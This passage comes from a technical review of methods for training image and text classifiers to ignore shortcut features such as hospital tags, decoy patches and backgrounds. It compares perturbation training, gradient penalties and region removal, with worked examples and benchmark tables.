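Σₙ [ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + α · max ℓ(f(xₙ + mₙ ⊙ ε), yₙ) ],

where the maximum runs over all changes ε with entries between −κ and κ. Here ℓ is the classification loss, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, so only the masked pixels change. The limit κ sets how far they can move, and α sets how much the second term counts. The label stays the same, so the network has to find the answer in the rest of the image.

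Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so Heo and colleagues try three approximations:

- **Random noise.** Add random noise to the masked pixels several times and average the losses. The average can be far below the worst case.
- **Gradient search.** Move the masked pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss, clip them to the allowed range, and repeat. Heo and colleagues used seven steps. The search can get stuck, so it may also underestimate the worst case.
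- **Interval bounds.** Compute a range that is certain to contain every possible output, and train on the worst output in that range. This can overestimate the worst case.

For example, with the toy score x₁ + 2s(x₂), a search that starts at brightness 1 gets stuck because the slope there is zero. Starting from a random brightness avoids this.

### An interval bound on one layer

Suppose the lung's cloudiness is 1 and the tag's brightness can be anything from 0 to 2. A small network computes

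h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂), score = h₁ − h₂.

The interval method carries the range through the network:

1. x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 3, so h₁ does too.
2. h₂ lies between 0 and 2.
3. The score is lowest when h₁ is lowest and h₂ is highest, which gives 1 − 2 = −1. The highest possible value is 3 − 0 = 3.

If the patient has pneumonia, training uses the score of −1, which gives a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. But the real score is 1 at every brightness in the range, which gives a probability of 0.73 and a loss of 0.31. The tag's two effects cancel, but the method doesn't account for this because it treats h₁ and h₂ as if they could vary independently. Training can tighten the bound by shrinking both of the tag's weights.

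This overestimate tends to grow with every layer. Heo and colleagues recommend interval bounds only for networks with fewer than four layers, although they also used them on seven-layer networks for the skin lesions and leaves. They started training with a range of zero width and widened it gradually.

### What perturbation training guarantees

The smoothing theorem in the same paper implies that a gradient penalty at the training points works only if the function is very smooth. For perturbation training, a second theorem limits how much the shortcut can change the output. The limit is proportional to the largest distance, along the shortcut, from any possible input to the nearest input on which training has achieved a low loss. For example, if training has achieved a low loss on tags of brightness 0 and 1, the largest distance is 0.5. Adding brightness 0.5 reduces it to 0.25, which halves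 the limit on the tag's effect without requiring a smoother function.

The proof assumes the output is exactly the same at every input covered in training, but a low loss still allows small differences. The theorem also includes no method for covering the possible inputs, which is hard when the shortcut consists of hundreds of pixels.

Heo and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a linear regression. Each of D irrelevant features equals the label y exactly, and one relevant feature equals y plus noise with variance 1/K. Training adds independent noise with variance 1 to the irrelevant features. The best weights are then

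1/(D + K) for each irrelevant feature and K/(D + K) for the relevant one.

With K = 10 and a single irrelevant feature, the model mostly uses the relevant feature, which has a weight of 0.91 compared with 0.09 for the irrelevant one. With 500 irrelevant features, each has a weight of only 0.002, but their weights add up to 0.98, leaving 0.02 for the relevant feature. The noise averages out over the 500 copies, so their mean predicts the label more precisely than the relevant feature does.

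A gradient penalty has the same weakness in this example. For a linear model, adding the noise raises the average squared error by the sum of the squared irrelevant weights, which equals the squared gradient penalty with λ = 1. With 500 features, that sum is only about 0.002. Penalizing the true worst case avoids this weakness, because the prediction moves by 0.98 if every irrelevant feature can move by 1 in the most harmful direction. The proposition therefore explains why random noise fails, but gradient search and interval bounds fail only to the extent that they approximate the worst case poorly.

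### Decoys that fill half the image

Heo and colleagues tested the methods on a harder version of Decoy MNIST. A decoy fills half of each image, and the decoy and the digit randomly swap places. The decoy's colour reveals the digit in the training images but corresponds to a different, randomly chosen digit in the test images. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Training method | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy on the worst digit (%) |
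|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1 | 10.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5 | 46.2 |
| Random noise | 29.5 | 19.5 |
| Gradient search | 67.6 | 51.4 |
| Interval bounds | 68.1 | 47.6 |
| Gradient search and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.8 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 96.9 | 95.0 |

The gradients suggest why the combinations do so much better. With the gradient penalty alone, the typical gradient on the decoy was 0.0023, but this was about a quarter of the gradient on the digit, because the penalty had made the network insensitive to both. With interval bounds alone, the gradient on the decoy was 5 percent of the gradient on the digit, but it was 6.7 in absolute terms. This network responded strongly to the digit but still responded to the decoy. The network trained with both methods had a small gradient on the decoy, in absolute terms and relative to the digit.

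The combination didn't need precise tuning. Average accuracy stayed above 95 percent when the researchers varied the penalty strength from 0.1 to 1.5 or the search range from 1 to 4. But they chose their settings using validation images with mismatched decoys, which are rarely available in practice.

Gradient search also helped other attribution penalties, raising average accuracy from 26.7 to 80.5 percent with integrated gradients and from 14.5 to 84.8 percent with contextual decomposition. In a small vision transformer, however, gradient search performed about the same with a penalty on attention maps (63.1 percent) as without one (64.6 percent).

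Perturbation training takes more time. On the skin lesions, gradient search took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training, and 7.0 times with the gradient penalty added. Interval bounds took 2.2 times as long, about the same as the gradient penalty alone. (The paper's text describes interval bounds as ten times faster than gradient search, but these measurements show a factor of about two.)

### A small gradient over a whole neighbourhood

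Ghitu and colleagues keep the gradient penalty but apply it to altered copies of each image as well. Their written objective is

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖,

where the maximum runs over all changes ξ of length at most ε. It penalizes the largest gradient on the masked pixels anywhere in this neighbourhood.

As in the previous section, a limit on the gradient throughout a region also limits reliance. If the masked part of the gradient is never larger than δ in the neighbourhood, and x′ differs from x only in the masked pixels, the mean value theorem gives

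|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ · ‖x′ − x‖.

This distance grows with the number of pixels changed. Changing 16 pixels by 0.5 each gives a distance of 2, while changing 400 pixels by 0.5 each gives a distance of 10. The same δ therefore provides weaker protection against a large decoy than against a small one.

The neighbourhood must also be wide enough to include points where the score changes with brightness. The score x₁ + 2s(x₂) has a slope of zero at brightness 1 but 1.08 at 0.9, so even a narrow neighbourhood reveals the dependence on brightness. The two-unit ReLU function is flat from 0.6 to 1, so a penalty at brightness 1 can detect the step only if ε is greater than 0.4.

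Ghitu and colleagues approximate the maximum in the same three ways: the largest value from random draws, a gradient search, and interval bounds. The interval version bounds both the forward and backward passes. For instance, if a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, its slope lies between 0 and 1.

However, the algorithms they print don't compute the written objective. They measure how much the gradient changes from its value at x:

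max ‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖.

For the linear score x₁ + 2x₂, this is zero because the tag's gradient is 2 everywhere, while the written objective gives 2. Adding the ordinary gradient penalty would solve the problem, since the largest gradient can't exceed the gradient at x plus the largest change. The paper describes minimizing both quantities together, but elsewhere it describes the method as adding only one term to the loss. An implementation should also penalize the gradient at x.

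The paper's theoretical argument that this approach is better than interval training on outputs is also weak. For a linear model with k irrelevant features, Ghitu and colleagues derive a limit on the irrelevant weights that is √k times looser for output-based training. The factor arises because they consider changes to one feature at a time, and it disappears when all the features are changed together.

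### Results on swatches, reviews and photographs

Ghitu and colleagues used the original Decoy MNIST, with small swatches in the corners, so their results aren't comparable with those for half-image decoys. They also added coloured patches to small skin images and words to IMDb film reviews. Every positive training review began with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah". They inserted one of the two words at random into each test review. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

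| Training method | Decoy MNIST | Decoy skin images | Decoy reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 | 48.4 | 0.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| Interval bounds on outputs, with gradient penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | – |
| Neighbourhood penalty, random draws | 88.9 | 69.5 | 74.0 |
| Neighbourhood penalty, gradient search | 89.5 | 70.5 | 83.0 |
| Neighbourhood penalty, interval bounds | 94.7 | 78.1 | – |

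On Decoy MNIST, the interval version reached 94.7 percent without weight decay, while weight decay may have contributed to the gradient penalty's 85.4 percent.

The interval version also suppressed the swatch much more selectively. The computed range of the gradient had a width of 0.9 for the swatch and 39 for the rest of the image, compared with 4.4 and 7.7 for the gradient penalty. But selectivity can't fully explain the method's success, because the interval version was also the most accurate on the leaves, where the widths were similar, at 89 for the background and 98 for the leaf.

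For the reviews, the researchers fine-tuned BERT. The search version replaced each planted or otherwise suspicious word with the listed word that produced the largest gradient. Average accuracy rose from 50.0 percent with ordinary training to 71.4 percent with the gradient penalty and 86.8 percent with the search. Worst-group accuracy varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.3 points for the search and 19.7 for the gradient penalty. The researchers didn't compare these methods with deleting the listed words, which would remove this shortcut completely.

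The interval version also needed fewer masks. On Decoy MNIST, its worst-group accuracy hardly changed until no masks were left, while the gradient penalty and interval training on outputs became much less accurate as the researchers reduced masks and weight decay together. When they reduced data and masks together, the interval version lost less than 10 percent in accuracy on both image datasets.

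Both teams also tested their methods on Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs with masks for the object and for misleading surroundings. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on six categories and measured relative core sensitivity. If a is the accuracy with noise on the surroundings, b the accuracy with noise on the object, and p the average of the two, this score is

100 × (a − b) / (2 · min(p, 1 − p)).

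The denominator is the largest difference possible for that average. Accuracies of 0.95 and 0.75, for example, give a score of 67.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Relative core sensitivity | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4 | 47.9 | Heo and colleagues |
| Gradient penalty | 88.3 | 52.5 | Heo and colleagues |
| Gradient search on outputs | 93.8 | 58.7 | Heo and colleagues |
| Gradient search on outputs, with gradient penalty | 94.6 | 65.0 | Heo and colleagues |
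| Ordinary | 99.1 | 48.5 | Ghitu and colleagues |
| Gradient penalty | 95.5 | 51.6 | Ghitu and colleagues |
| Neighbourhood penalty, random draws | 98.2 | 62.4 | Ghitu and colleagues |
| Neighbourhood penalty, gradient search | 99.1 | 68.5 | Ghitu and colleagues |

The perturbation methods reduced reliance on the surroundings more than the gradient penalty did, with a smaller loss of accuracy. In a test with stronger noise on the surroundings, accuracy fell by 8.9 points for the ordinary network, 6.1 for the gradient penalty, and 0.8 for the combined method. These measurements don't depend on attributions, but the noise closely resembles what the perturbation methods train on. The tests are also small. The accuracies that Ghitu and colleagues report are all consistent with a test set of 112 images, where one image separates 98.2 from 99.1 percent.

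### Removing whole regions

Noise leaves a decoy partly visible. Some newer methods remove or isolate whole regions of the image, and use attributions to decide which ones.

In *Did Models Sufficient Learn?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of regions whose removal would change a network's predicted category. They fill these regions with background from another picture, keep the original label, and add the new image to the training data. Nobody has to supply masks. If a network recognizes swans by the lake around them, training it on images with the lake replaced should teach it to use the swan.

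They tested the method with CLIP, a pretrained image model, on 100 ImageNet categories. Accuracy rose by 1.6 points on ordinary photographs and by 1.7 on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions. In a revised version of the paper, they filled the regions with blurred and averaged content from the same image instead, and the gains grew to 3.2 and 7.0 points. On ImageNet-R, changing the filling helped more than the original method did. They didn't compare against randomly chosen regions, which did almost as well as carefully chosen ones in the X-SHIELD experiments.

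This method can make a shortcut unnecessary without stopping the network from using it. A network that has learned to recognize swans without a lake might still call a duck on a lake a swan. The method could also strengthen a shortcut. On an X-ray, it might remove the cloudy part of the lung and keep the label "pneumonia", so that the hospital tag becomes the best remaining clue. The revised version keeps only altered images that the network still classifies correctly, but a network that uses the tag would classify this X-ray correctly, so the X-ray would be kept.

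Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) use masks to prevent this mistake in *Where Not to Learn*. They divide each image into 50 regions and search for the few that best support the network's answer when it is given only those regions. They penalize the network's score for the most influential region alone, but only if that region lies outside the object's mask. They also penalize large gains from adding further regions outside the mask. The search uses only forward passes, and they run it every tenth step on images that the network already classifies confidently and correctly.

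On photographs from Saliency-Bench, accuracy rose from 60.8 to 65.5 percent for CLIP and from 51.5 to 56.9 percent for a vision transformer, but only from 55.0 to 55.9 percent for a ResNet-101. The most influential region was on the object more often, but the researchers measured this with the same attribution method they used in training. They didn't replace the backgrounds to test whether the models relied on them. Training CLIP took about 11 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning.

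They also tested the idea on AgentCPM-GUI, a multimodal language model that operates Android phones. Given a screenshot and an instruction, it writes a short line of reasoning and chooses where to click. The mask is a box around the correct button. Fine-tuning with the attribution penalty raised the share of successful clicks from 84.6 to 89.2 percent. These figures fit 55 and 58 successes on 65 test screens, so the improvement may be only three clicks. The printed algorithm doesn't define the penalty for the agent. If the penalty were a fixed number, it would have no gradient and couldn't change the model's weights.

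Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, combine gradient search with an explanation loss. Their search can change every pixel slightly, not just the masked ones. The total loss has four parts:

- the usual classification loss;
- a penalty if the prediction or the GradCAM map changes under the worst perturbation found;
- a penalty if the GradCAM map differs from a reference mask;
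- a term based on blending pairs of images.

A stable map can still highlight a hospital tag, so the reference mask has to direct the network to the right region. The researchers report 37 percent higher accuracy under attack, better accuracy on unaltered images, and 16 percent more training time. However, a network that resists tiny changes in every pixel may still change its answer when a whole tag is removed. The chest X-ray experiments also showed that a network can learn to use the background in ways GradCAM doesn't detect.

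### Choosing realistic changes

The methods with the strongest guarantees are the hardest to scale. Ghitu and colleagues ran the random and search versions on ResNet-18 and BERT, but not the interval version. Its accuracy on Decoy MNIST also fell quickly as they added layers to the network. With three layers, the random and search versions had up to 40 percent higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods.

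Even an exact worst case covers only the changes that the researchers allow. Varying pixels independently within a fixed range mostly produces noise, and a narrow range may not include an image without the tag. A wide range does, but it also includes many patterns that no camera would produce, and training against all of them can reduce accuracy. This matters in practice, since the skin-lesion networks still relied on the coloured patches after perturbation training. For a known object like a tag, training could instead include realistic replacements, such as another hospital's tag or plain background, which would match the changes that the network will encounter in use.

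Most of these methods still need someone to mark what is irrelevant. Heo and colleagues call this work laborious, and the phone agent's developers name it as their main limitation. If the shortcut is a scanner's contrast, no mask can separate it from the lung, but researchers can vary the contrast of the whole image and train the model to give the same diagnosis.
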